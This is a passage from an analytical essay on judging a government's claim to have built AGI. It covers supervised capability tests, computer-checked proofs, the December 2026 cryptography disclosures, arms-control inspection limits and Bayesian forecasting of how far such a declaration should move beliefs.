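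A lack of published research was a better clue in 1942 than it is now, because AI companies often keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Flyorov also learned only that a project probably existed. Similar evidence would not confirm a claim of AGI, because a country that is bluffing may well have a real project that has not succeeded.

Researchers can tell outsiders whether the system works, which inspecting chips cannot reveal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, searches by intelligence agencies that start from the people most likely to be involved, and fake recruitment offers to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project. These ideas are meant for enforcing restrictions on AI, but interviews would also be useful after a claim of AGI. However, a scientist whose family lives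 under the government being investigated may not feel free to answer honestly.

### Letting outsiders use the system

The most convincing thing a government could do is publish the model's weights, as the Chinese companies did. A government that thinks AGI gives it a military advantage is unlikely to do this. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) described three ways China might handle a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the model would stay inside laboratories and ministries, and the rest of the world would hear only rumours.

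Opening the system to the public over the internet would reveal less about its design, but users could not tell whether the answers came from the government's own model, a foreign company's model or human workers. The government could also slow or withdraw the service if the results became embarrassing.

A supervised test could deal with these problems. Suppose a government claims that its system is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level on Google DeepMind's scale. The test could work as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

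1. **Write the claim down.** The government signs a definition and a pass mark before anyone sees a question. The testers draw 60 occupations by lot from a long public list of mental work. The system passes if it does at least as well as the median professional in 40 of them. If it could really match professionals in only half the occupations on the list, it would reach 40 by luck less than 1 percent of the time.
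2. **Freeze the system.** The government computes a digital fingerprint of the model's files and hands it over. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but it would change if anyone altered the files, so the government cannot train the system on the questions later without detection.
3. **Write the questions afterwards.** Teams from several countries, including a rival, write new tasks and keep them on computers with no network connection. Some tasks should take days, and some should require learning a new skill, such as translating an invented language from a grammar book. Professionals do the same tasks, so there are human scores to compare.
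4. **Cut the system off.** The machine stays in the government's own building. Inspectors check that nobody is inside, block every outside connection and leave one cable, which they monitor, for questions and answers. The system gets a stored library in place of the internet. This prevents it from passing questions to foreign servers or to hidden experts.
5. **Ask a great deal at once.** The testers send 100 short tasks in each occupation, 6,000 altogether, and allow two hours. If each would take a professional three hours, people would need 18,000 working hours, so 9,000 of them would have to work simultaneously.
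6. **Look for a renamed model.** The testers give the same questions to the best known models and compare the mistakes. If the new system does much better than all of them, it is not simply one of them with a new name.
7. **Mark the answers blind.** The markers receive human and machine answers mixed together, and the testers publish everything, including the failures.

The fourth and fifth steps work only together. A team of 500 people could produce the 6,000 answers in two hours by correcting a chatbot's drafts, if each draft took ten minutes. A determined government could find that many people, but it could not easily hide them in a building that inspectors had searched.

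Inspectors would still have to trust the government's computer to calculate the fingerprint correctly at the end, or bring their own machine, which the government might not allow near its model. The sixth step would not detect a model stolen from a foreign laboratory before the laboratory released it. Passing the checks would therefore be good evidence that the government had a very capable system, but weaker evidence that its own scientists had built it.

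The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of officials and experts who wanted governments to be able to test AI systems independently. They thought existing benchmarks were poor at measuring strategically important abilities, such as automating research or working without supervision for long periods. A two-hour test would miss most of these abilities, which is a reason to include long tasks.

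### A proof that a computer can check

A government that refuses such a test could still publish something that is hard to fake. The best example is a solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, written so that a computer can check it. Lean, the most widely used program for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the reader does not have to trust the author. Nobody can have leaked the answer because nobody knew it.

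On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew the three the next day because of a sign error. Lean, a program that checks proofs, would not accept a step with a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code for Lean. That is far more than a hidden team of mathematicians could plausibly have produced.

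People still have to check that the theorem written in the computer's language is the one mathematicians cared about, because a flawless proof can establish something slightly different and much easier. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, makes this point about AI's recent discoveries in that field and notes that the checking often needs human experts.

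Outsiders cannot tell from a proof which AI system found it. Before 2026, an AI-written solution to a famous problem would have been strong evidence that a country had an exceptional system. Now a ministry could give the problem to an American model and publish the answer as its own. Outsiders could reduce this risk by choosing new problems and asking for solutions in a supervised test.

Even a genuine proof leaves most of the definition of AGI untested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. That is impressive for problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, but they were all in mathematics, where a computer can check answers and a developer can use those checks to train a model through millions of attempts. Nobody can automatically mark a negotiation, a lesson for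 a struggling pupil or a judgment about which of two witnesses is lying, so a system could be excellent at proofs and mediocre at all of these.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Some abilities are too dangerous to demonstrate in public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or explain the methods, and they dated the discoveries only to "recent months". They said they had told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose.

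Two companies that sell AI announced an impressive achievement and showed no evidence, which on its own is close to the kind of declaration a sceptic should ignore. But US and British government agencies had already backed up part of it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace it faster. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

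Whitehouse's agency has the expertise to judge such a claim, but it had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Martin does not report whether the British repeated the work or accepted an American assessment. If they accepted the American assessment, the NSA and the NCSC count as one confirmation. Whitehouse confirmed only that the discovery was real, and referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. The companies wrote that researchers had found the weaknesses while testing models. That leaves open how much of the work the models did, which someone judging whether an AI had exceptional abilities would want to know first.

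People's actions afterwards are also evidence. The companies said they would move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which costs money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. If that is true, the agency took the discoveries seriously. But Britain's NCSC kept its deadlines, still advising organisations to finish the most urgent changes by the start of 2031.

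When the details are public, outsiders can check a claim quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The cryptography blog explained that the attack was extremely easy to check, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret keys. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers that included a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Within days, outside experts judged that the attack needed far too many resources to be a practical threat, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

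Someone who can completely break a cryptographic algorithm can prove it without revealing the method. A doubter creates a lock and keeps the key secret, and the claimant works out the key and sends it back. But this might not have worked in December, because a successful demonstration would have shown which algorithm was weak. A weakness may also only somewhat reduce the computation an attack needs, leaving the attack impractical and the claimant with no key to send back. Withholding the details was probably sensible, but it meant the public had to rely on other people's word.

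### When a rival's word is worth something

The best confirmation can sometimes come from a rival that has examined direct evidence and would have preferred to find nothing. When Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in 1949, for example, the United States had its own physical evidence and did not want the Soviet Union to have a bomb.

Anthropic and OpenAI meet these conditions only partly. They compete for customers, and Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that they had tested each other's public models. But both gain when people believe that AI can do remarkable things, and they wrote their December statement together. Neither said it had checked the other's discovery, and the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. NSA and NCSC were better witnesses, because both are responsible for protecting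 systems that use this cryptography and are unlikely to invent a reason to replace it.

If China let the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examine a system and CAISI agreed that it was AGI, outsiders should take this very seriously, because the department CAISI belongs to would much rather announce the opposite. An American general who called the system AGI while asking Congress for a bigger AI budget would be less credible, since the US air force overestimated Soviet missiles when it stood to gain from a large Soviet force. An ally's confirmation based on a classified briefing would add little unless the ally said what it had checked for itself.

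### Why inspection is hard to accept

Most governments would probably refuse a full inspection, and even one making a true claim might have good reasons to. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to catch cheating without giving an enemy too much help in planning an attack, and often they can't. One of their cases is Iraq after 1991, where a thorough search for weapons would also have shown the Americans how the regime protected itself.

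Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and the technology is built into both sectors. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but one checking whether an AI system has military uses would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it, all of which could reveal commercial and military secrets. They therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would not work. They would prefer leading states and companies to agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or built-in markers.

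Several groups proposed ways to verify AI agreements in 2025 and 2026, and many of their ideas try to avoid revealing what a model knows by monitoring the hardware instead. For example, a power meter can show that a site is training a large model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven wanted inspectors on site and six wanted satellite surveillance. Other proposed measures included tamper-proof cameras, chip registers and mathematical proofs of which training run had taken place. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could probably keep control of chips they know about. They consider finding hidden chips the weakest part of verification, and expect it to get harder as developers need fewer chips.

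These proposals partly answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because they would let inspectors count chips and limit training without reading anybody's code. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out whether governments would accept the intrusion, which Coe and Vaynman think usually decides the matter. The proposals also don't answer the harder question of what a trained system can do or what its owner uses it for.

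A government that declares AGI, unlike one that has promised not to build it, wants people to believe the system exists, so inspectors don't have to search the country for it. The government can choose the building, keep the weights secret and let testers see only questions, answers and the outside of a locked room. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is therefore a much weaker objection to this kind of test than to a treaty.

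Testing would still leave some of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the testers would learn what the system does badly, roughly how fast it works and where at least one of its data centres is. The United States and China would risk little by revealing one data centre, since they have many, and nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If a weaker country with a single data centre and a hostile neighbour let testers in, the neighbour could learn what to bomb. Its refusal to be tested at home would therefore be less suspicious than an American or Chinese refusal, at least until somebody offered to hold the test in a neutral country.

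## How much a declaration should change a forecast

When a government declares AGI, forecasters will have to put a probability on the claim before any tester gets near the system. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In odds, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds the day before the announcement, and the posterior odds are what they should be after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

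Suppose a forecaster gives a middling country a 1 percent chance of having AGI, and then its president declares that the country has it. The forecaster thinks a country with AGI would make that declaration 10 percent of the time and a country without it 1 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

1. The prior odds are 1 to 99.
2. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 99.
3. As a probability, that is 10 ÷ (10 + 99), or about 9 percent.

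A declaration of AGI can be more likely false than true even if countries without AGI declare it only 1 percent of the time. If 100 of 10,000 countries had AGI and 10 of those declared it, 99 of the 9,900 countries without it would also declare it, so only 10 of the 109 declarations would be true. Concluding from the 1 percent rate that a declaration is 99 percent likely to be true is a kind of confusion that *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, calls a typical mistake.

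A likelihood ratio of 10 is also too high for a declaration made without evidence, because a government without AGI could make it almost as easily as one with AGI. If both are equally likely to make the declaration, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 1 percent, however rare or surprising such declarations are.

Suppose the country passes a supervised test like the one described earlier, with outside testers and new questions. Suppose also that a country with AGI would pass 90 percent of the time, and a country without it would pass 1 percent of the time because of a leak or a trick the testers missed. The likelihood ratio is 90, so a pass raises the odds of AGI from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48 percent. The forecast is no higher because the forecaster initially gave the country a 1 percent chance of having AGI, and a country without AGI also has a 1 percent chance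 of passing, so the two explanations end up about equally likely. A second pass would raise the forecast to about 99 percent, provided that whatever fooled the first testers could not fool the second.

The same evidence takes a leading AI country, with a prior of 30 percent, much further:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that is equally likely either way | 1 | 1% | 30% |
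| Declaration that is ten times likelier if true | 10 | 9% | 81% |
| Supervised test passed | 90 | 48% | 97% |
| Supervised test failed | 0.1 | 0.1% | 4% |

People often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Raising a claim with a prior probability of 1 percent to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, while a claim with a prior of 30 percent needs a ratio of only about 2.3.

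### Choosing the prior

The prior depends heavily on what the speaker means by AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean article on whether the forecast "AGI 2027" can be graded, compares two predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027, but did not define it. A few months earlier, a panel of experts and proven forecasters had considered a strict definition, under which AI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Their median date was 2050. The two forecasts came from different people, but the 23-year gap must be mostly due to the definition.

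A forecaster could therefore give the United States a high prior of having AGI under a loose definition and a very low one under a strict definition. If the government has not said which definition it means, the forecaster should make both forecasts. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* grades its predictions on all their conditions, not just the easiest, and a government's claim should be judged the same way.

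The forecast should also depend on who supposedly built the system. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11 percent chance that a group in a government project will develop the first AGI, and an 87 percent chance that a group in a for-profit company will. Only about a hundred people answered each question, but the difference is large. A minister's claim that a state laboratory has built AGI should therefore start from a lower prior than the same claim about a well-known company.

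Priors also go out of date. Many people shortened their forecasts in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of those changes, welcomes them but argues that many people were catching up with evidence they should have used months before. It puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Even for a forecaster who rejects that figure, a prior from early 2026 would be a poor starting point for judging a claim made in 2027.

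A forecaster whose prior already includes a country's chips and engineers should not count them again when its president mentions them in a speech declaring AGI.

### When a refusal counts against the claim

If a government declares AGI and then refuses a test, the refusal is also evidence. Suppose the leading country, with its 30 percent prior, makes a declaration that carries no information by itself. A test would do the country little harm, so a forecaster might think it would refuse 20 percent of the time if it had AGI and 80 percent of the time if it did not. The second figure is below 100 because a leader whose own engineers have deceived him might agree to a test. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, and the forecast falls from 30 percent to about 10.

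Suppose the country has one data centre and a hostile neighbour, so it has good reason to refuse whether or not it has AGI. It might refuse 90 percent of the time if it had AGI and 95 percent of the time if it did not. The forecast falls only from 30 percent to 29. With a good excuse, the refusal is almost no evidence against the government's claim, but it is never evidence for it.

A government can reasonably cite security to keep foreigners out of a particular building. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors who enter a data centre to verify its computing power could accidentally learn about its security systems. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, suggests that fairly minor steps could limit this exposure, such as keeping the computers that train the most advanced models away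 from those that run military AI. Security is a poor reason, however, for refusing to let outsiders send questions to a system hosted elsewhere.

A government could also say that nobody knows how to verify such claims yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, lists verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem, but it is mainly about proving that a country's systems obey certain limits, which is harder than showing that one system works.

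On the day a government declares AGI, there will probably have been no time to arrange a test, so a forecaster can infer little from the lack of one. A refusal to allow testing should count more heavily against the claim as weeks pass and credible testers offer to come.

### Reported results, track records and motives

A government will probably try to say something more convincing than "we have AGI". For example, a minister might say that the system has passed a secret internal test as strict as the supervised one. The likelihood ratio would be 90 if outsiders had watched the test, but they have only the minister's word that the system passed.

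D'Agostini handles second-hand evidence of this kind with a "lie factor". This is the chance that the witness reports the result when it did not happen, divided by the chance that the witness reports it when it did. Call it λ. It is 0 for a minister who never invents a pass and 1 for one who would announce a pass regardless. If p is the chance of passing with AGI (0.9) and q the chance of passing without it (0.01), then

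likelihood ratio = [p + λ(1 − p)] ÷ [q + λ(1 − q)]

| Lie factor | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 48% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 31% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 30% |

Even a lie factor of one in a hundred halves the weight of the evidence. At one in ten, it hardly matters how strict the secret test was, because the minister's report would have a likelihood ratio of only 10 if every AGI passed the test and nothing else did.

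The government's track record is the best guide to the lie factor, and it should include the times the government had nothing to announce and stayed quiet. Suppose a ministry had 30 chances to announce a success. On 10 of them it had a real success, and it announced 8. On the other 20 it had none, but it made 2 false announcements. A fifth of its announcements were false, but its lie factor is (2 ÷ 20) ÷ (8 ÷ 10) = 0.125, because it could have bluffed on 18 other occasions and did not. Nobody will have such a complete record for a real government, but a forecaster can still ask how often it has kept quiet when it could easily have made a false claim. The forecaster should give most weight to its record on claims that outsiders could not check, since autocracies seem to inflate mainly those.

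A government's track record should change the lie factor but not the prior. Between North Korea's hydrogen bomb claims of 2016 and 2017, the prior rose and the lie factor did not fall. A forecaster who used a single "credibility score" for the country would have confused the two.

A motive to declare AGI weakens the declaration as evidence when it tempts a government without AGI more strongly than one that has it. The president's declaration in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 10, because the chance of declaring AGI was 10 percent with it and 1 percent without it. A month before an election, those chances might be 15 percent and 5 percent. The ratio would drop to 3, and the declaration would raise the forecast from 1 percent to only about 3 percent. If instead the country buys all its chips abroad and its supplier has promised to cut off anyone who reaches AGI, a declaration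 would put its chip supply at risk. The chances might then be 3 percent and 0.1 percent, giving a ratio of 30 and a forecast of about 23 percent.

Supporting statements from ministries, state media and scientists count as separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Four independent endorsements, each five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, which would raise a 1 percent prior to 86 percent. If all four endorsers are repeating what one laboratory told them, as with the Hanxin chip, the combined ratio is 5, which would raise the prior to only 5 percent.

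### One hundred and ninety governments

A forecaster can think any particular government is very unlikely to make an empty declaration and still expect to hear one eventually. If each of 190 governments had a 0.1 percent chance of making one in a given year, there would be about one every five years on average.

1. The chance that a given government makes no empty declaration that year is 0.999.
2. If they act independently, the chance that none of the 190 makes one is 0.999^190, or about 0.83.
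3. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 17 percent.

The chance of at least one empty declaration rises to about 61 percent over five years. If there were also a 2 percent chance of a true declaration each year, forecasters should expect about 0.19 empty declarations and 0.02 true ones annually, so roughly nine in ten declarations would be empty.

That proportion applies only before the reader knows which government made the declaration. The United States and China account for nearly all of the 2 percent, so a declaration by either should be given a much higher chance of being true than one in ten, and a declaration by almost any other government a much lower one.

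The 0.1 percent chance per government is a guess. At 0.01 percent, the yearly chance of at least one empty declaration is about 2 percent, and at 1 percent it is 85 percent. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on official declarations apparently ended without one after seven months, which is slight evidence against the 1 percent figure. Seven months without a declaration would happen about 90 percent of the time at 0.1 percent per government and about 30 percent of the time at 1 percent. Governments also don't act independently. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of India in 1998, and one declaration of AGI could prompt several more.

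### Whether AGI is declared, whether it exists and whether others act

If a small country declared AGI tomorrow without evidence, that would settle whether any government will make such a declaration, but it should hardly change the estimated probability that AGI exists. The probability that other governments will act as if AGI exists may rise considerably.

The wording of a forecasting question determines which of these forecasts it measures. Metaculus has long asked when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In the second half of 2026, the median answer from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been February 2033 in June, so it moved more than two years earlier within months.

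Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires one unified system to meet every criterion to count as "tested". The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it images and sound as well as text. It must also complete a robotic assembly task. Administrators judge the tests, so a president saying "we have AGI" would not settle the question.

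The Metaculus question requires a general AI system to be devised, tested and publicly announced. A government's bluff would not count, because no system would have been devised. A secret AGI would not count either, because it would not have been announced, so the question would stay open and the median would remain in the future. The date is therefore a forecast of public, proven AGI, which could come well after AGI itself. The robotics requirement probably pushes it later still, because a system could match people at most cognitive tasks but still be very bad at assembling a physical model. Metaculus's question about a "weakly general" system had a median of 3 September 2027, more than three years earlier.

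A forecaster can't use either date directly as the prior for a government's claim. The forecast for the harder question gives a 25% chance before late March 2028, but it covers every developer in the world and leaves out systems that nobody has announced. The forecaster has to divide that probability among countries and then add something for secret projects.

Whether others act on a declaration depends on what they believe and fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. A forecaster might therefore give a declaration a 1 percent chance of being true and a 40 percent chance of prompting a rival to raise its AI budget within a year. These estimates are consistent because the rival's legislators may be less sceptical than the forecaster, or may think that even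 a 1 percent chance is too much to ignore.

Forecasts of reactions are probably the least reliable of the three. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise a simulated National Security Adviser during an AI crisis. Such games are good for finding reactions that nobody had thought of, but players do not bear the consequences of their choices, so the results are not a reliable guide to how often each reaction would occur.

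AI forecasters may not help much yet either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse on conditional ones, such as what will happen if a certain party wins an election. "If this government declares AGI, will its neighbour attack?" is a conditional question. Governments may also be more likely to declare AGI during a crisis, so an attack might follow a declaration without being caused by it.

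### Whether the inputs are only guesses

The first answer above comes from multiplying two guesses, so it is still a guess, and nobody should report it as "9.17 percent". But someone who reads the news and decides a claim is "probably nonsense" has also used a prior and a likelihood ratio, without writing them down. D'Agostini argues that nobody can get from evidence to the probability of its cause without somehow assigning a prior.

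The choice of inputs matters much more for the leading country than for the middling one. For the middling country, a prior between 0.1 and 3 percent and a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3 for an unsupported declaration give a probability between 0.1 and about 8 percent that the claim is true. People who disagree about the inputs can therefore still agree that the claim is probably false. For the leading country, a prior between 10 and 50 percent and a ratio between 1 and 10 give a probability between 10 and 91 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the claim is probably true, and an honest forecaster would say so and look for better evidence.

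Historical cases don't give a reliable base rate for these numbers because famous claims are a biased sample. The method is therefore mostly useful for keeping an argument orderly. Two analysts who disagree can use it to find out whether they disagree about what the country's engineers can build or about how likely its president is to make a false claim, since those questions need different evidence.

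### Whether heavy discounting would miss a real breakthrough

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow more often than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

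This is a reason not to assume that everyone with a stake in a claim is lying. Todd says his own 2025 forecasts were also too slow, which makes his verdict a little more credible, although he was already arguing then that AGI could come by 2030. But he was grading predictions by people who were about to release products that customers could try, so his result supports a high prior for countries with such companies and gives little support to a minister's claim about a secret system.

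*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) makes a more general case for open-mindedness. In its example, many people draw a ball from an urn and all report that it was black, then one person reports a white one. Nobody knows how common white balls are or how often people misreport, so the model infers both from the reports. A long run of identical reports suggests that white balls are rare, but also that witnesses make few mistakes. These two effects cancel, and with a very long run the chance that the ball really was white approaches 50 percent.

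Palonen then adds false reports of white balls to the model. After three of them, the chance that a new report is true is still about 20 percent. For very long runs, this chance simplifies to 1 ÷ (k + 2), where k is the number of known false reports, so ten would leave about 8 percent. On this model, the false claims by Richter, Chen Jin and the Iranian admiral are no reason to treat the next claim as impossible.

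The model assumes, however, that people are as likely to misreport a common event as a rare one. That assumption suits a physicist reading an instrument, but governments have a reason to claim AGI falsely and, except for secrecy, seldom have one to deny it falsely. Palonen thinks people need clear grounds for trusting reports of rare events less, and a government's incentives are clear grounds.

Palonen also recounts a point by the philosopher John Earman. When a witness says that John Doe has won the lottery, the listener should consider not only that witnesses are wrong 10 percent of the time, but also how likely a mistaken witness would be to name John Doe. A false report could have named anyone, so the detail makes the report more believable. But a government that declares AGI is like John Doe announcing his own win, since he would name himself even if he were lying. Details make a declaration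 more believable only if a bluffer would have been unlikely to choose them, such as a solution to a problem that a rival set last week.

A forecaster who gives little weight to a bare declaration can still recognize a true one quickly, as long as someone tests the system. If the forecast stays at 1 percent after the speech, it rises to 48 percent once the system passes one supervised test and to about 99 percent once it passes two. Even a 1 percent chance of something so important is ample reason to ask for access, pay for testers and warn the people who would need to respond.

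### What to do on the day of an announcement

AGI Society's response to the claims of September 2026 is a good model. Four days after Huang's post, AGI Society had set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers had already proposed for general intelligence. It also quoted what Brockman actually said, including "For me personally, I do think we're there", which is an opinion and not a company's declaration. A forecaster could go in this order:

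1. Copy down the exact words in the original language, with the speaker's office and any definition given. Check whether the claim is about a government system, a company's product or a new name for old technology.
2. Write down the probability you would have given yesterday, for that country and that definition. If the speaker gave no definition, do this for a loose one and a strict one.
3. Estimate how likely the same speech would be if the claim were false, given the government's record and what it stands to gain. With no evidence attached, use a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3.
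4. Look for evidence that the government does not control, such as public access to the system or a statement by a rival that has examined it. Trace each endorsement to its origin, and count those with the same origin once.
5. Ask for a supervised test. If the government refuses, decide whether the excuse would be a good one for a country in its position that really had AGI.
6. Publish separate forecasts for whether the claim is true, whether other governments will make similar ones, and whether anyone will act on it. Give ranges.
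7. Set a date to look again, and until then change the forecasts only for new evidence. The tenth broadcast of the speech is not new evidence.
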